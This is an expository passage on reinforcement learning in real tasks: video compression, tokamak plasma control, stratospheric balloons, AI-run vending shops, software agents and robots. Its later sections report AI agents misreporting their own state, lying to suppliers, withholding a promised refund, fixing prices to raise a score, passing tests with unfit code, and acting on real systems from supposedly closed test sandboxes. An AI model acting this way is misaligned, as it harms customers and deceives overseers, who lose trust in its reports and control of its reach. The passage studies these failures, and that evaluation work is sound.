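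A five-second clip at 30 frames per second has 150 frames. With 256 possible settings for each frame, there are 256¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶¹, sequences of settings, which is close to Allis's estimate for Go. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained MuZero to choose the settings for 20,000 short videos. They didn't need to build a simulator, because MuZero could train on the real VP9 software, which compressed each video with the settings MuZero chose and measured the result.

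The reward was harder to design because MuZero had to produce high-quality video while keeping the file within the budget. Quality here means PSNR, which measures how closely the compressed pixels match the originals. The researchers first tried subtracting a penalty for excess data, but no single penalty weight suited every video. They then made MuZero compete with a running average of its own results for the same video and budget.

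| MuZero's earlier average | New attempt | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units over budget | 5 units over budget | +1, whatever the quality |
| Within budget, quality 38.0 | Within budget, quality 38.2 | +1 |
| Within budget, quality 38.0 | Within budget, quality 37.9 | −1 |
| Within budget | 5 units over budget | −1, whatever the quality |

MuZero therefore learned to stay within the budget first and then to improve quality. The average it had to beat kept rising slightly as it improved.

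The researchers tested it on 3,062 new clips. To save time, it used its network's first choice for each frame and did not search. A version that was also rewarded for saving data produced files 6.28% smaller than VP9's standard method at the same PSNR. It went over budget in 16% of cases, compared with 64% for the standard method.

The saving depends on how one measures quality. Under VMAF, which is designed to reflect what viewers notice, it was 1.88%, less than a third of the saving under PSNR, the measure MuZero had trained on. Mandhane and colleagues suggest using VMAF in the reward instead, which would be easy because a program can calculate it.

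YouTube then used the system on part of its live traffic. DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average 4% reduction in the data rate. According to Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023), the team later extended the work to how the codec groups frames and which ones it uses as references. Both reports come from the company itself, but they describe a product in use, a stage few game-playing methods have reached.

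### Holding a plasma in place

A *tokamak* is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to keep plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas, away from its walls. Researchers hope to use tokamaks to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. The TCV tokamak in Switzerland has 19 magnetic coils for controlling the plasma. A tall, narrow plasma holds its heat better than a round one but is less stable.

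Engineers usually design separate controllers for a tokamak plasma's position, current and shape, and must redo much of this work for each new shape. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) replaced these controllers with one small network. Ten thousand times a second, the network takes in 92 magnetic measurements and the target shape, and outputs a voltage for each coil.

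The network trained in FGE, a simulator that models the plasma's shape and current but simplifies its internal pressure. The researchers ran 5,000 copies at once, usually for one to three days. They added realistic delays and sensor noise, and varied properties they couldn't measure exactly, such as the plasma's electrical resistance. The network had to find voltages that worked across the whole range.

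The engineers also knew that the simulator, FGE, was inaccurate under certain conditions. If the simulated plasma entered those conditions, the run ended with a large penalty, so the network learned to stay where the simulator was reliable. This is a sensible way to use an imperfect simulator, but it protects only against errors the engineers know about.

The reward turned the error on each target into a score between 0 and 1, then combined the scores. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give one formula for doing this:

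reward = (the sum of wxe^(αx)) ÷ (the sum of we^(αx)).

Here x is the score for one target, w is its weight and α is zero or negative. Suppose the plasma's current scores 0.9 and its shape 0.3, with equal weights. If α is 0, the reward is the average, 0.6. If α is −5, the reward falls to 0.33, close to the worse score. The network then gains little by perfecting the current while the shape is wrong.

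The trained network worked on the real machine without further training. In a test that changed the plasma's current, height and shape, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the current and 0.75 centimetres in the shape. The researchers had considered 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres reasonable limits. The same approach produced several more complicated shapes and held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

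Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that conventional methods could probably also have held the two plasmas, after a great deal of work. Their method mainly reduced design effort, because researchers could get a new shape by changing the targets and the reward and then retraining the network.

The researchers also had to check what the network did about anything the reward left unspecified. When the reward covered only position and current, the network made the plasma rounder, which removed the instability it would otherwise have had to control. This was a good solution if the goal was only a steady plasma, but not if someone wanted to study a tall plasma and had forgotten to include its shape in the reward.

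A year later, Tracey and colleagues, including many of the same researchers, wrote that learned controllers had seen limited use because training took too long and some quantities settled slightly off target. They gave the network both the current error and its accumulated total, so that a small but persistent error would become noticeable. Together with better rewards, these changes improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation and cut the time needed to learn a new task to a third or less. Experiments on TCV supported the simulated results.

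Another team tested a learned controller on HL-3, a tokamak in China. According to *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024), the learned controller ran for 400 milliseconds alongside the conventional one, followed four shape targets closely, and kept the plasma's position about as stable as the conventional one did.

In October 2025, DeepMind began working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company building a larger tokamak called SPARC. Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reports that the company planned to use TORAX, DeepMind's plasma simulator, to look for efficient settings before SPARC was fully switched on in late 2026 or early 2027. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *With AI alliance, Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next* also describes letting AI guide SPARC's control system. Because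 SPARC was not yet running, this work had to start in the simulator.

### Steering balloons with the wind

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. A balloon could pump air in or out to change its height, but only the wind could move it sideways. To stay within 50 kilometres of a place on the ground, it had to find heights where the wind blew in a useful direction. It could measure the wind only where it was and had to rely on forecasts for everywhere else.

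A balloon that can go up, go down or stay every three minutes has 3⁹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁵⁸, possible sequences of decisions over two days. Loon's engineers had spent years refining a set of rules, called StationSeeker, for making these decisions. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes how Loon and Google trained a network to replace StationSeeker, using tens of millions of simulated flight hours. They used a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible future rewards instead of only their average.

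In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric looney tunes using RL*, a set of notes on the researchers' *Nature* paper, tkukurin (2020) reports that the reward was 1 at each step the balloon was within 50 kilometres and fell gradually further out. A second component encouraged the network to save power. The simulator used reconstructed historical weather because ten years of flight records contained too little information about what would have happened if a balloon had gone elsewhere.

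Loon first flew a balloon with a learned controller over Peru in July 2019, near one that used StationSeeker. The learned controller stayed closer to its target. A later version, Perciatelli44, then steered several balloons over the Pacific for 39 days, or nearly 3,000 flight hours in total. The notes give these results:

| | Perciatelli44 | StationSeeker |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 79% | 72% |
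| Power used in range | 29 watts | 33 watts |
| Power used 50 to 100 km away | 55 watts | 39 watts |
| Time taken to return to range | 3.3 hours | 5.0 hours |

StationSeeker and Perciatelli44 differed by about 1.7 hours a day in time spent within range. StationSeeker headed for the centre of the circle and often drifted out the other side, while Perciatelli44 stayed near the edge if the wind there was suitable. Perciatelli44 received the same reward anywhere in the circle, so it had no incentive to use power to reach the middle.

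Loon made the learned controller part of its normal operations, with a separate safety layer around it, but Alphabet closed the company in 2021. X's *Loons Final Flight* explains that the route to a viable business had proved "much longer and riskier than hoped". Keeping balloons in range more often was useful to Loon, but the reward did not account for whether enough customers would pay for the service.

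The Google team released an open simulator of the task, which Greaves and Castro (2022), in *The Balloon Learning Environment*, describe. Other researchers could then check whether the task needed reinforcement learning at all. Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, point out that earlier studies had mostly compared learned controllers with hand-written rules. They wrote a planner that needs no training:

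1. It generates several possible plans, such as climbing to a certain height and staying there.
2. It uses a model of the balloon and the forecast wind to predict where each plan leads, and selects the best one.
3. It calculates how small changes to each action would affect the result, and improves the plan up to 100 times.
4. It carries out the first few actions, then plans again with new wind measurements.

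The planner minimises the squared distance from the station in kilometres, plus a penalty of up to 2,500 for a low battery. An empty battery therefore counts about as much as being 50 kilometres away. Moving closer to the station improves the score at every distance, whereas maximising time in range would treat a balloon 49 kilometres away the same as one at the station.

In the open simulator, the planner stayed in range up to 24% longer than Perciatelli44, or 1.8 hours more per day. This implies that Perciatelli44 was in range for only about 7.5 hours a day, or 31% of the time, far below its 79% over the Pacific. The simulated winds were probably much harder to navigate. The planner needs more computation during the flight, and nobody has shown that its advantage carries over to a real balloon. Still, the result weakens the claim that the balloon task was too complicated for planning with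 a model.

### What these tasks kept from games

The three tasks had real consequences, but the systems could practise without them:

| Task | Where the system practised | What it could do | What the reward measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | The real codec | Choose one of 256 settings per frame | Quality within a data budget |
| Plasma | A physics simulator | Set 19 voltages | Distance from the target current, position and shape |
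| Balloons | A weather and flight simulator | Go up, go down or stay | Time within 50 km, and power use |

Engineers could run each task many times, calculate a score and start again after a failure. They also kept the learned system's job narrow. On TCV, for example, a conventional controller created the plasma before the network took over. The bakery had few of these advantages.

The balloons were furthest from a game because they flew for weeks with no chance to start again. Candido notes that engineers had rarely used reinforcement learning on physical systems under such conditions. Even so, the rule for success never changed, and no other agent tried to change the balloons' goal.

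### A vending machine with real customers

Running a shop is a closer match for the bakery. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built both a simulated vending business and a real one. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simulation, in which an agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. A program calculates sales from factors such as the price, the season and the weather. The score is the agent's net worth, including unsold stock.

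Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average, $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for one person who tried the task once. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In one failed run, the model acted as though it had closed the business when it hadn't, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Such failures showed no clear link to when the model's memory filled up.

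Anthropic and Andon Labs then let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's account, *Project Vend* (2025), the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service, while people restocked the shelves. Claudius's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

Some of its mistakes were ordinary business errors. It ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Others depended on having real customers:

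- Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. It offered a 25% staff discount although nearly all its customers were staff.
- An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube. Claudius started stocking metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.
- It told customers to send money to a payment account that did not exist.

The simulated customers in *Vending-Bench* responded to prices but could not ask for a discount, so a model could do well without ever having to refuse a friendly request. The comparison is inexact because the two tests used different models and tools, and because employees of an AI company are probably more inclined than most customers to try to confuse an AI shopkeeper.

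In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, Claudius used newer models, first Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It had better records of stock and customers, and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The business expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare. A second agent, acting as chief executive, reduced discounts but approved requests for lenient treatment far more often than it refused them. Anthropic credits the improvement more to the checks and procedures than to the second agent.

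Customers still found weaknesses. Claudius was ready to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price until somebody pointed out that US law forbids trading in onion futures. It also offered an employee a security job at less than the legal minimum wage. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded a similar machine in their newsroom to give away its stock, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

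The simulation also changed. *Vending-Bench 2*, from November 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. The score is the final bank balance. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 at its release, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000.

Opus 4.6's result also shows that the bank balance does not measure how the money was made. The model was told to do whatever it took to maximise the balance. Andon Labs found that it promised a customer a refund and did not send it, lied to suppliers and, in a version with competing machines, arranged to fix prices. Each of these could raise the score in the simulation, but in a real shop the customer could complain and the price-fixing would be illegal.

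### Software that passes its tests

A program that passes its automatic tests can still be unfit for use. METR studied this gap in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) by giving 18 tasks from large open-source software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had already written tests for these tasks, and the agent's code passed those tests in 38% of attempts.

METR's reviewers then checked whether the projects could accept the code as it stood, and found that none of it was ready. Code that passed the tests often lacked documentation or tests of its own, or was hard for other programmers to maintain. METR estimated that fixing it would take 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task.

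The agent had therefore done useful work, but the 38% measured only whether its code passed the tests. The sample was small and the model dates from early 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents. The difference between the two measures matters more, because a better model could pass every test and still leave the same extra work unless its training or instructions covered what the tests leave out.

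### From virtual worlds to robots

Google DeepMind presents SIMA 2's skills, such as navigation and tool use, as steps towards robots, but it tested the agent only in virtual worlds. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested the connection more directly in *D2E*. They trained a model on more than 1,300 hours of recorded computer use, mostly games, and then on robot tasks. The model succeeded in 96.6% of trials on LIBERO, a set of tasks such as moving objects on a table, and 83.3% on a navigation benchmark. This suggests that learning from games can be a useful starting point for robot training. But LIBERO is a simulator, so its result doesn't show that the skill transfers to a physical robot.

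Simulations built for a particular robot have clearer benefits. Nvidia reported in 2025 that it had generated 780,000 artificial examples of robot movements in 11 hours for GR00T N1, a model that controls humanoid robots. The model still needed real recordings, but adding the artificial examples gave a 40% relative improvement in performance over using the real recordings alone.

These results fit the plasma case, where FGE helped because it modelled the coils, delays and instabilities of the machine the network would later control. A video game's designers have no reason to model the friction in a robot's fingers, so the knowledge most likely to carry over from games is more general, such as how to recognise objects or break a task into steps.

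### When the sandbox is not closed

All these tests assume that the evaluator knows where the environment ends. If a simulated customer never gets a refund, no one loses money. But in 2026, several AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that agents in supposedly closed tests had acted on real systems.

Unlike AlphaZero, an agent that can write and run its own programs may affect its surroundings in ways its designers did not foresee. Evaluators therefore have to test the sandbox as well as the agent, and retest it for each new model, because a sandbox that contained a weaker model may not hold a stronger one. Until they do, a reckless action during a test may have real consequences.
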